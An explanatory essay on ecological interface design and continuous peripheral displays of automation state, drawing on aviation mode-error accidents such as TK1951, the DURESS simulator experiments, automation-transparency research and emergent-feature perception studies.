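# Ecological interface design and continuous peripheral displays of automation state

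## The problem of automation that works without showing its state

Ecological interface design is a method for building displays that show the constraints on a piece of work, so that people can see what they would otherwise have to work out. Engineers developed it for the control rooms of nuclear and similar plants. A continuous peripheral display shows the state of something at all times, in a form that a person can take in while attending to something else. Automation is any machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do, from a cruise control to a program built on a language model. Both ideas apply when a person is responsible for the automation's work. While the automation runs, that person usually has other work, called the primary task, but still needs to know whether the automation is doing its job. Aviation has unusually good records of what happens when the person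 does not know.

### One word on a screen

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800, flight TK1951 from Istanbul, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The autopilot was holding the aircraft on its path, and the autothrottle was controlling its speed by adjusting engine power. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and too high, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. They selected a mode that gives a steady rate of descent.

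That selection normally puts the autothrottle into a mode that holds a chosen speed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the autothrottle instead went into "retard flare", a mode that pulls the engines back to idle just before the wheels touch the runway. One condition for this mode is a height below 27 feet. The aircraft was at about 2000 feet, but the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground, was reading -8 feet and had registered no fault. Nobody had commanded the change, and at first the only sign of it was the word RETARD at the top of the pilots' main screens.

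Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the same Board, reports that the speed fell for 100 seconds. The crew wanted it to fall for the first 70 seconds, but it kept falling for the last 30, when it should have stopped. By then the crew were working through the landing checklist, a laminated A4 card that can block the captain's view of his speed display when he holds it up to read. The stick shaker, which rattles the control columns shortly before the wings lose their lift, went off at 460 feet. The recovery failed, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

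Dekker gives three reasons why a label like RETARD is a poor way to show what automation is doing. First, readers must already know what the word stands for, and RETARD stood for two modes. The harmless one normally gives way to a mode that protects the speed, while retard flare holds no speed. Nothing in the pilots' training or manuals explained that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying. Second, reading a word takes the eyes and mind off other tasks. Third, a word names a state without showing any behaviour. RETARD stayed on the screen unchanged while idle power, which was at first exactly what the crew wanted, became what would bring the aircraft down.

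The Board put more of the blame on the crew than Dekker did. It listed a failure to monitor airspeed and nose attitude among the causes, and noted that the frame of the airspeed indicator changed colour and flashed at 126 knots, well below the selected 144. Dekker, whose report came out ten months before the Board's, had objected to the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which in effect told pilots to distrust the automation and monitor it more closely. He wrote that decades of research show people are poor monitors of automation that nearly always works. That is a good reason to doubt the manufacturer's remedy. But the airspeed was displayed continuously throughout, so the Board's observation is also a reason to doubt that a continuous display will solve the problem by itself.

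Other crews have also missed changes on the mode display. In an eye-tracking study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001), which Dekker cites, pilots did not look at the display during 62% of the automatic mode changes they did not expect. In 40% of those cases, they still had not looked ten seconds after the box highlighting the new mode disappeared. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing research that put undetected mode changes at 30 to 40%. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered uncommanded mode changes and 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display announced every change in the normal way. Rosenkrans also quotes a 737 captain whose aircraft dropped out of the mode that follows a selected heading after it hit another aircraft's wake. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them,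 when they were about 70 degrees off course.

### Mode errors and low observability

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode of a device while the device is in another. Psychologists first studied such errors on simple devices like word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Cockpit automation also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting it into an unsafe condition. A pilot who doesn't notice that the situation has changed can therefore make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods concluded that the old concept was too narrow and that pilots need mode awareness, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and to anticipate what it will do next.

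Pilots can be surprised even by changes that their own actions cause. In the Bangalore crash that Sarter and Woods discuss, a pilot entered a lower target altitude, which would normally have changed only the target. Because the aircraft happened to be within 200 feet of the previous target altitude, the entry also switched the aircraft into OPEN DESCENT mode. In this mode the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier, and the crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

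Sarter and Woods then put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight with events designed to test their grasp of the automation. When they had to abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they left it connected. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed procedure without understanding what was going on. Some of the pilots who got it wrong could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing. They had the knowledge but could not use it in time, so training alone probably would not solve the problem. Sarter and Woods blamed both gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation and displays that left them to infer its behaviour from scattered indications.

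Later, Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, described machines that start actions without an operator's consent but lack the means to inform the operator at the right time and in the right way. Such machines combine high autonomy with low observability. Observability is how well a person can tell, from what is in view, what the automation is doing and where it is heading. High autonomy is tolerable while the automation's model of its situation is correct. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) examines what happens when the model is wrong and the system acts correctly for a situation it is not in. The autothrottle on TK1951, for example, did what it should do in an aircraft about to touch down, but the aircraft was not about to touch down.

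### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, prepared for publication by the Royal Society in 1990) that the fault in such accidents lies in automation that gives people too little feedback. He disagreed with the natural reaction, which is to conclude that there is too much automation and hand some of the work back to people.

In one of his cases, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, a fuel leak made one wing lighter than the other, and the autopilot again compensated. The crew found out only because a gauge puzzled the flight engineer.

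Norman's argument rests mostly on an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer had warned the captain that they were too low, and the captain had not replied. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead, but he rarely answered anyone, so the first officer did not take his silence as a sign of trouble. Norman reasoned that if people can lose track of a human pilot's state just as they lose track of an autopilot's, automation itself is not to blame.

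Norman then asked the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the engine loses power or the fuel drains away, the first officer would probably remark that he was having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. The captain would learn of the problem while there was still time to think about it. An autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Norman's explanation is that the automation does not need the feedback. A designer asked to automate a function has finished when the function works, so information for the person in charge looks like an extra.

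He wanted automation to provide continual, unobtrusive information, as members of a good crew do for each other, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a system that did this. He did not want more alarms. Cockpits already had too many, and each alarm typically monitors one quantity and sounds at one threshold.

Three incidents and a thought experiment are weak support for a general claim, and some of Norman's own material complicates it. The autopilots in the 747 and the leaking aircraft worked by turning the control wheel in front of the pilots, so the crews had continual feedback, but they missed it. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a simulator at NASA, where the flight engineer overlooked the turned wheel even though he had read the original report. A wheel a few degrees off centre is easy to overlook. It also shows only the size of the correction,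 when the 747's crew needed to see how much more correction the autopilot could make.

### Functional state, and how people learn it

How much correction remains is an example of functional state, which is how a system stands in relation to its purpose and its limits. Sensor readings and log entries are evidence about functional state, but someone has to infer the state from them. On TK1951 the readings were a speed, a height and the word RETARD, from which the crew had to infer that nothing was holding the speed any longer and the aircraft was using up its margin above a stall.

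Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the difference with shoelaces. In their example, a person has to tie a shoe, without seeing it, by typing commands to two robot arms. Fifteen dials show the positions of each lace, each arm and the shoe, with one dial for each of the three dimensions. The dials show every position, but it would be very hard to tie a knot or notice that a lace had snapped. Control rooms traditionally worked this way, with one indicator for each sensor, and operators had to combine the readings in their heads. Once something had broken, operators could not work out some of what they needed to know from the readings.

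There are three ways for a person to learn the functional state of automation.

*Asking for an explanation* means opening a log, looking something up or questioning the system or a colleague. It can produce a detailed answer, but only for someone who already suspects there is something to ask about. The TK1951 crew knew they had an altimeter problem, because the safety pilot mentioned it and the captain agreed, but their training had given them no reason to connect it with the engines.

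*Being alerted* means that a signal appears when a limit is crossed or a fault is detected. As Sarter points out, an alarm shifts the operator's attention without leaving the choice to the operator, which is right for an emergency. But an alarm depends on somebody having foreseen the fault and chosen the limit. The false reading of -8 feet set off no fault warning because the altimeter system treated it as valid. The stick shaker did get the crew's attention, but only when there was hardly any height left in which to recover. A quiet alarm panel is also ambiguous, because it looks the same when all is well as when there is a fault the alarms cannot detect.

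*Perceiving the state continuously* does not depend on a person suspecting a problem or on a threshold being crossed. A person can see a margin shrinking while it is still large, and can see that all is well, which an alarm panel never shows. However, the display takes up space permanently, and people may stop noticing it, as they did the control wheel. Continuous perception does not replace the other two. A crew that sees its margin shrinking will still want to ask why, and still needs a stick shaker in case nobody is looking at the display.

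### Two traditions

Ecological interface design grew out of work on nuclear control rooms and other process plants, much of it by Jens Rasmussen at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Rasmussen and Vicente named the method and set its main aim in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* (1988). "Ecological" refers to a school of psychology, associated with James Gibson, that studies how people and animals directly see what their surroundings allow them to do. The designer begins with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the plant on several levels from its purposes down to its parts, and then looks for a visual form that lets operators see how the levels relate.

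The method rests on Rasmussen's distinction between three levels at which people control what they do. The same cockpit supplies an example of each.

- *Skill-based* behaviour is smooth and needs little conscious thought. A pilot flying by hand keeps the nose steady against the horizon with small movements, and does not decide on each one.
- *Rule-based* behaviour matches a familiar cue to a practised response. The stick shaker goes off, and the pilot pushes the throttles forward and lowers the nose.
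- *Knowledge-based* behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, for situations that no rule fits. A pilot would have to work out that the left altimeter is wrong, that the autothrottle relies on it, that the autothrottle is therefore behaving as if the aircraft were landing, and that nothing is now holding the speed.

Reasoning of that last kind is slow, and a crew one minute from landing has little time for it. In *Ecological interface design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) ask designers not to force people to work at a higher level than the task requires. The label RETARD falls far short of that goal. Pilots ordinarily monitor speed using perceptual skills, but to work out from the label that nothing was holding the speed, they needed a chain of deductions, one step of which was missing from the manuals. Vicente and Rasmussen also ask designers to support all three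 levels. A single green light would demand very little thought, but it would be useless to an operator who has to reason through a fault that nobody foresaw.

Calm technology came from office computing. Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, set out the idea in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996). They expected computers to surround people, and thought this would be bearable only if most of the machines stayed out of the centre of attention most of the time. They used "periphery" to mean whatever people are attuned to without attending to it explicitly. A driver who is not listening to the engine, for example, still notices an odd noise from it at once. Calm technology lets information move from the periphery to the centre of attention when it matters, and back afterwards.

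Their best-known example is the Dangling String by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, a length of plastic hanging from a small motor in an office ceiling. Computer network traffic drove the motor, so the string twitched now and then when the network was quiet and whirled noisily when it was busy. People nearby could tell how heavy the traffic was without looking at a screen.

Ecological interface design has a method for working out what to show and how to show it, but its typical user is a control-room operator whose primary task is the plant on the display. Calm technology starts with people who are busy with something else, but offers much less guidance on what to show them. The string showed how much traffic was on the network, but not whether the right data was reaching the right machines. Aviation researchers have taken a step towards combining the two approaches, notably Nikolic and Sarter,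 who signalled mode changes in pilots' peripheral vision.

AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, raise the problem again. They can work in the background for long stretches while their users do something else, and checking their work mostly means stopping to read text. Woods (2025) applies the old warning about literal-minded machines to them, arguing that an agent may act correctly according to its model of the world when the real world is different, and that the harm grows with the authority people have delegated to it.

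## Working out what the display must show

Designers must work out which facts make up the functional state before they can draw a display of it. In ecological interface design, they do this with a work domain analysis, which describes the purposes, laws and parts of the thing that people or machines act on. The analysis leaves out who acts on that thing and in what order.

Designers have traditionally started with a task analysis, which lists the actions an operator takes to carry out each task. Vicente and Rasmussen objected that a display built from such a list suits one way of doing the job and can get in the way of others. The list also doesn't cover faults that nobody foresaw. A description of the plant is still useful during such a fault, because the laws of physics still apply and the operator can only respond with the equipment that is there.

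The analysis does not prescribe a particular look for the display. One of the method's developers is often asked what an ecological interface looks like, and replies in the post *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) that the question is impossible to answer. The method is a way of exploring a work domain in the hope of finding representations that help people think about it. The four interfaces shown in the post have no common form.

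### The two-reservoir plant

Vicente and Rasmussen explained the method with a simulated heating plant called DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation). Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can feed either of two reservoirs, and each reservoir has a heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying as much water as outside users demand. The controls take effect only after a delay. Heating an empty reservoir or letting one overflow damages it. The plant is much simpler than a power station but considerably more complex than the usual laboratory tasks. Later experiments used an interactive version, DURESS II.

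The analyst begins by setting a boundary, which for DURESS encloses the streams, heaters and reservoirs. The people who use the water are outside it, and the operator sees their demand as a number to meet. Anything outside the boundary shows up only through its effects inside. If the pressure fell in the main that supplies the plant, for instance, the operator would see the flow drop but would have to look elsewhere for the reason.

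*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) uses work on aircraft to explain that the analyst must also choose a time span. Keeping an aircraft stable happens over seconds, following a path over minutes and planning a flight over hours. A display for avoiding high ground has to allow for the seconds an aircraft needs to pull up before it settles into a steady climb, but a display for planning a route can ignore them. Most of the ecological displays for vehicles that van Paassen and colleagues knew of covered a single time span. For automation in the background, the right span depends on how long people look away. Someone who looks up every ten minutes needs to see what could go wrong before the next look, which readings for the present second will not show.

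### Five levels of description

The analyst next describes everything inside the boundary at the five levels of the abstraction hierarchy. Each level describes the same plant in different terms. The table describes DURESS at each level, and its last column gives the likely source of each kind of information in a real plant of this type.

| Level | What it describes in DURESS | What the operator needs to see | Where the information comes from |
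|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supplying enough water at 40 °C and 20 °C | Demand and outflow, target and actual temperatures | Settings, flow meters, thermometers |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy | What enters, what leaves and what is stored | Flow and level meters for mass, calculation for energy |
| Generalised function | Adding, storing and removing water and heat | Flow in each stream, rate of heating | Flow meters, heater power |
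| Physical function | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs | Settings, and whether each pump is on | The equipment itself |
| Physical form | Location and appearance of the parts | Layout and connections | Drawings, inspection |

An analyst can start at any level. The level above shows why something is needed, and the level below shows how it is achieved. For example, water must flow into the first reservoir because the mass balance needs a source, and the balance matters because the reservoir has to meet demand. A pump and three valves provide the flow.

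Few of these links are one to one, and the tangles show operators where an action will have side effects. Temperature depends on both energy and mass:

T = E / (V × ρ × c)

Here E is the heat energy stored in the reservoir, V is the volume of water, ρ is its density and c is its specific heat capacity, the energy needed to warm a unit of mass by one degree. Adding 10 litres of water at 10 °C to 10 litres at 40 °C brings the temperature down to 25 °C, even if the heater is working properly. Changing the heat does not alter the amount of water, so it is best to settle the volume before the temperature. In an experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak (1986) with a similar system, which Vicente and Rasmussen cite, most participants learned this after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to learn it sooner from a display that shows the link between volume and temperature.

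Other side effects come from how engineers built the plant. Because either stream can feed either reservoir, an operator who changes the flow to one reservoir can accidentally disturb the flow to the other. Giving each reservoir its own stream would remove this problem, but then a blocked pump would leave one reservoir without water.

The effects of a fault spread up the hierarchy. A crack in a reservoir disrupts the storage of water and heat, then the mass and energy balances, and finally the supply to the users. An operator who notices that the supply is in danger can follow the same links down to the crack, and at each level can ignore the parts of the plant unrelated to the problem.

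With the links in place, the analyst lists the variables at each level and the constraints on them. Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish constraints that come from the plant's purposes, from natural laws and from the way the plant was built. The analyst then checks which variables a sensor can measure. A conventional diagram of DURESS, with readings beside a drawing of the pipes, covers the purposes and the hardware but leaves out abstract and generalised function, the two levels that connect a valve setting to a goal. Some of the missing variables have to be calculated. For example, no ordinary instrument measures the heat energy in a tank, so software calculates it from the volume and the temperature. The result is useful to the operator, but it cannot be used to check the thermometer because it depends on the thermometer's reading.

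### A leak that shows in the balance

The mass balance for one reservoir is

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

The left side is the rate at which the volume changes, and W_in and W_out are the rates at which water enters and leaves. Suppose 12 units of water flow in every second, 9 flow out, and each unit takes up one unit of volume. The volume should then rise by 3 units a second. If it rises by only 1, the remainder is 12 − 9 − 1 = 2, so the reservoir is losing 2 units a second by a route not on the plan.

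None of these readings looks alarming alone. The inflow and outflow may be just what the operator intended, and a low-level alarm would not sound because the volume is rising. With separate dials, the operator would have to remember the law, subtract the outflow from the inflow, and compare the result with the speed of the volume needle.

Vicente and Rasmussen's display shows most of this with a shape they compare to a funnel. The width of the top shows the inflow, the width of the bottom shows the outflow, and the line joining them slopes according to the difference. With 12 units coming in and 9 going out, the slope corresponds to a rise of 3 units a second, but the water level drawn beside it rises at only 1 unit a second. Comparing a slope with a movement still takes some attention. A designer who expected leaks could make the comparison easier by drawing the measured rate of rise next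 to the expected one.

The mismatch proves that something is wrong, but the cause may not be a leak. An inflow meter that reads 2 units too high would produce the same picture, so designers also have to test such displays with faulty sensors. The plant must also measure the volume independently, because if the software estimated it by adding up the flows, the figures would always agree and the leak would never show.

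The display can reveal this leak even if nobody foresaw it. Vicente and Rasmussen gave this as their main reason for expecting the method to work in abnormal situations. Mass and energy are conserved whatever has broken, and operators can only cope with the fault using what was built into the plant, so a complete hierarchy should include both the conservation laws and the available equipment. They acknowledged a weakness with their example of the shoe tied by remote control. If a lace snapped, it would help to know its tension, but no dial shows this because the designer never thought it relevant. People who use an ecological display therefore have to trust that the designer chose the right properties to show.

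### The three design principles

The analysis determines what the display must show. Vicente and Rasmussen thought designers should judge this content by reasoning and reserve experiments for decisions about its form. In 1992, they proposed three design principles, each supporting one of Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour.

To support skill-based behaviour, the display should let operators act on it directly, and small movements should combine into larger ones just as small parts of the display combine into larger parts. In DURESS, the operator changes a valve by dragging a small triangle along its scale instead of typing a command.

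To support rule-based behaviour, each constraint in the work domain should have one cue on the display, and each cue should always stand for the same constraint. In the mass balance, a vertical line always means that inflow equals outflow. The label RETARD on TK1951 broke this principle because it stood for two modes.

For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should present the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason with a displayed model of the plant instead of keeping one in their heads. Suppose the temperature of the first reservoir drifts. The display shows whether the relation between energy and temperature has changed, which would point to the volume, or whether the stored energy has changed. If the stored energy has changed, the operator checks the energy going in and out. If the energy inflow is at fault, the operator checks whether the problem comes from the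 water or the heater.

These aims can conflict. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that making a display very easy to perceive might make problems harder to solve. They would then give up some ease of perception, because operators are in most danger when they have to reason. But the operator they describe is already looking at the plant. Someone working on another task has to notice the trouble before reasoning about it, so a peripheral display may have to show less detail, with a fuller display available elsewhere.

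### Experiments with DURESS

The first experiment, in Vicente's *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991), compared a display of the physical components with one that also showed their functions. Specialists in heat and fluid systems and novices watched the plant behave normally, develop faults or change at random. They then had to diagnose what had happened and recall the state of the plant. Vicente used recall to measure understanding because research on expertise had shown that experts remember meaningful situations well. He concluded that a display based on the abstraction hierarchy can better support reasoning because it more closely matches an expert's mental model. But the participants did not have to run the plant, so the experiment did not test whether the display would help them control it.

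Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994), in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*, reasoned that people who work with an ecological display should gradually learn a correct model of the plant and then cope better with events nobody anticipated. Because that kind of learning takes months, their study was much longer than the previous one.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports the results of a six-month study using DURESS II. One group used an ecological display and the other a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, the groups swapped displays. Overall, the ecological display helped participants detect and correct faults faster and diagnose them more accurately. The gains were in handling faults, where the theory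 predicts the largest benefit. Individuals differed substantially, so the average is a poor guide to what any one operator would gain.

The comparison does not show which part of the method helped, because a display of this kind both adds information about balances and functions and draws it as shapes. Separating the two effects would require another display that gives the same added information in plain numbers. The participants also had no other job while they ran the plant, so their faster detection does not guarantee that someone writing a report beside the display would notice a problem.

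Such results are harder to apply to other displays because designers use the method in different ways. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On*, reviewed the applications published since Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 article. They found that 40% did not cite the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, although the design principles rest on it. Projects also differed in how they used the abstraction hierarchy, and some added other stages of cognitive work analysis, a larger set of methods that begins with the work domain. McIlroy and Stanton noted the method's flexibility but asked designers to report clearly what they had done and what they had changed. Designers may have used the theory without citing it, but a reader told only that a display is "ecological" cannot tell which principles its designers followed.

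### Whether automation belongs in the analysis

In the original version of the method, the abstraction hierarchy contains no controller, human or automatic. It describes what is possible in the plant, and the operator decides what to do. In Vicente and Rasmussen's description of DURESS, the operator sets every valve, pump and heater. But they also listed automatic control as a feature of modern plants, where operators spend most of their time monitoring.

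Adding a controller to DURESS shows what the original hierarchy leaves out. Suppose an automatic controller keeps the water level constant by adjusting the inflow. Users draw 9 units a second, and the stream can supply at most 12. When a leak of 2 units a second begins, the controller raises the inflow to 11 and the level doesn't change. If the leak grows to 3 units, the inflow reaches its limit, and any further growth makes the level fall. An operator who watched only the level would not learn of the leak until then. The autopilot in Norman's 747 hid a failing engine in the same way.

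A display of the mass balance would reveal the leak much earlier, because 11 units would be coming in and 9 going out while the level stayed flat. The valve's scale would show how much further the valve could open. But to interpret the display, the operator would also need to know that a controller was holding the level, what level it was set to hold, and which sensor it relied on. The TK1951 crew lacked this kind of information about the autothrottle.

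Furukawa, Nakatani and Inagaki added such information to an ecological display. Their display shows the automation's intention, meaning the goal each automatic controller is working toward, the means it is using and how that goal contributes to the top goal of the whole system. These are the why and how links of the abstraction hierarchy, applied to what the controller is currently doing. In an experiment with a partly automated process simulation, participants performed significantly better with this display than with a standard ecological one. Both displays were ecological, so the gain came on top of what an ecological display already offered. Furukawa later used the same approach for people supervising a team of robots. Li and Burns have also worked on modelling automation as part of the analysis.

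One argument for showing less comes from Amelink's work on unmanned vehicles with different degrees of automation, which Van Paassen and colleagues discuss. As automation takes over more of the control, the operator can deal with the vehicle at a higher level, and the functions that the automation controls become less relevant to the display. The operator of a vehicle that steers itself can concentrate on resources and the mission. Van Paassen and colleagues add that automation does not always take over the lowest-level functions first. A car's navigation device chooses the turns, while the driver still chooses the destination and steers.

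Leaving out what the automation handles saves space and attention, and is reasonable as long as the automation works. On TK1951, the automation handled speed. A compromise is to leave out the details of an automated function but show its margin, such as how far the speed is above a stall or how much more water the stream can supply. According to van Paassen and colleagues, how far down the display has to go depends on how well designers can predict, model and automate the faster events. The designers of the autothrottle did not predict that a false height could register as valid.

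### Automation that people see through or see into

Vicente and Rasmussen wanted the computer to be as transparent as possible, so that operators would feel they were controlling the inner workings of the plant directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. It can mean that people *see through* a technology that works so smoothly they do not notice it, or that they *see into* automation and can observe its goals, activities, limits and effects. Skraaning and colleagues prefer "apparency" for the second meaning.

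Looking through a display without noticing the computer is harmless when the computer only draws the picture, but when it also opens valves or moves control surfaces, the person in charge needs to see what it is doing. Skraaning and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately designed MCAS to run without the pilots noticing it.

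Making automation visible has helped operators in some conditions and not in others. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when they could see the automation that works on individual components, such as the controllers that regulate equipment, the interlocks that block unsafe actions and the systems that protect the plant.

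In the remaining experiment, the automation took control and carried out operating procedures, and the crews could follow it on dedicated displays. This time Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the benefit. They concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

The cause of the result is unclear because more than one thing had changed. Showing the current step of a procedure may not be enough for operators to judge whether the plan behind it still fits the state of the plant. A separate display also gives operators another place to look and leaves them to relate the automation's actions to the plant's state. An intention-represented display shows the actions and the state together, which may be why it did better. But it was tested in a process simulation, so it would not necessarily have fixed the problems with the procedure automation.

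Evidence from military research is also mixed. Chen and colleagues developed the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which sorts the information a software agent should show its operator into levels. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments meant to validate it. More transparency only sometimes improved performance as the model predicts. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on trust were convincing in some experiments but appeared in only parts of the data in others. One experiment found small gains in operators' awareness of the situation, and another found none. Designers had also assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, so the experiments did not all test the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues thought it premature to treat the model as validated.

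These findings suggest that the display should not show everything known about the automation. In the DURESS example, operators can use the controller's target, sensor and remaining range to judge whether the water supply is safe, and for how long. A full list of the controller's steps would give them much more to read without helping them judge this any better.

### Work that no physical law governs

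DURESS is a convenient example because physics supplies its abstract function level. A common objection is that the method suits only systems like it. Much other work depends mainly on what people want, have promised or are allowed to do. An equation for conservation of mass cannot describe a hospital's operating schedule, for example. *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* (Wong, 1997) calls such areas of work intentional domains.

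Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, reply to several concerns and misconceptions about the method, some of which arose from their own projects. They ask designers to look past the label to the method's general lessons for complex systems, and they expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on representations that support productive thinking. On this view, the method depends on finding what limits and shapes good action in the domain, whether or not there is a physical process to draw. *Ecological Interface Design: Some Premises* (2000) counts design intentions and organisational structure among the constraints, alongside physical laws and equipment.

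Displays for pilots already combine the two kinds of limit. Van Paassen and colleagues describe one that marks where a pilot could place a waypoint and still reach a given point at a set time. People chose the arrival time, while physics determines how fast the aircraft can fly and how steeply it can descend. The pilot sees one region that satisfies both limits and does not need to know the source of each.

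Even when a system obeys known physics, the analyst must choose how to describe it. A pilot can think of an approach in terms of height and speed, or in terms of energy, which the engines add and the pilot can trade between height and speed. Both are correct, but they make different problems easy to see. Van Paassen, Mulder and van Dam (2005), in *“Meaningful Physics” or Finding a System Description Suitable for Ecological Interface Design*, advise designers to consider several descriptions at the level of abstract function, possibly side by side, and to look for ones that match the user's controls and the system's purpose. An analyst of a hospital schedule has to make the same kind of choice with less guidance from textbooks.

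This answers the claim that the method cannot be used outside physical systems, but part of the objection still holds. The mass of water in a plant is conserved, so a mass balance that does not add up always means a fault in the plant, the sensors or the analysis. People can break rules, change them or never write them down, and a display can check an action only against the rules that someone has put into it. A display based on rules is therefore much more likely to miss unforeseen faults than one based on physical laws. An abstraction hierarchy for an AI agent that writes software would have to rely almost entirely on these weaker constraints.

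Sometimes people can create a stronger constraint. In double-entry bookkeeping, accountants record every transaction twice, as a debit and as a credit, so that the totals must agree. This rule is a human convention, but a difference between the totals reveals a mistake even if nobody had predicted it, much as the mass balance reveals a leak. The check does not catch a payment that is recorded correctly on both sides but sent to the wrong person, because the totals still agree.

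## Turning the variables into a shape that can be read at a glance

A work domain analysis gives the designer a list of variables and the relations between them. One dial per variable would show every variable but not the relations, as with the fifteen dials in the shoelace example. Ecological displays draw related variables as parts of one figure so that people can see the relation. For example, the sloping side of the DURESS funnel shows the relation between inflow and outflow.

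### Emergent features

That slope is an emergent feature, a visible property that appears only when several variables are drawn together. Symmetry, parallel lines and closed outlines can be emergent features too. Suppose an aircraft has four engines that should all run at the same temperature. If the display prints four numbers, the pilot has to read and compare them one by one. If it shows four bars side by side, their tops form a level line when the temperatures are equal. One hot engine breaks that line, and the pilot can see the break before knowing any of the temperatures.

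Psychologists have studied this advantage with simpler figures. People can tell a left-leaning stroke from a right-leaning one faster when both have the same corner added, even though the corner itself carries no information. The corner turns one stroke into a closed triangle and the other into an open arrow, which are easier to tell apart. This is called the configural superiority effect, and *Neural Signatures of the Configural Superiority Effect and Fundamental Emergent Features* points out that only a few additions produce it. When the extra lines create no new feature, they make people slower.

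The advantage shrinks gradually as the arrangement becomes less regular. Fox, Harel and Bennett (2017), in *How Configural Is the Configural Superiority Effect?*, showed eight students four pairs of parentheses and asked them to find the odd pair. The researchers rotated one parenthesis in each pair, in steps of six degrees, away from a parallel or symmetrical arrangement. The students took longer as the rotation increased, but they made errors in fewer than 3% of trials throughout. A display whose bars line up only roughly should therefore keep part of its advantage.

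Studies of medical monitors also suggest that the benefit is mostly speed. Visual Patient replaces the usual numbers and curves with an animated figure of the patient. In *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction*, participants who saw a scenario for three seconds correctly perceived a median of six vital signs with the figure and three with a conventional monitor. With ten seconds, they perceived six with either. *A Review of Visual Representations of Physiologic Data* describes an experiment by Blike and colleagues (2000) in which people recognised a problem sooner from shapes with emergent features than from numbers, but no more accurately. Such displays therefore help people who can spare only a glance much more than people who can study a monitor for as long as they need.

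Emergent features may also make a shape easier to identify when other objects surround it. Surrounding objects usually make a shape harder to identify, especially away from the centre of gaze, and similar objects usually do the most harm. In *Emergent features break the rules of crowding*, Melnik, Coates and Sayim (2020) found an exception using pairs of chevrons that formed either diamonds or Xs. When the surrounding shapes were diamonds, people identified a diamond better than an X.

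### What a shape can hide

Joining variables into one object does not guarantee a useful emergent feature. Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, measured how quickly and accurately people identified a system's state from four displays. People did best with a new display designed on ecological principles, followed by a bar graph, plain numbers and a polar graphic. A polar graphic plots each variable along a spoke and joins the points into a polygon, so it is a single object, yet people did worse with it than with numbers. A bar graph's bars are separate objects, but people can compare their heights directly. Holt and colleagues concluded that the ranking fits an explanation based on emergent features and contradicts one based on perceptual objects.

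A shape can also make single values harder to read. Suppose a rectangle's width shows a vehicle's speed and its height shows the time it has been driving, so that the area shows the distance covered. Two hours at 60 km/h and three hours at 40 km/h then produce rectangles of the same area. This is useful for comparing distances, but someone checking for speeding has to ignore the area and measure the width, which is awkward if there is no scale.

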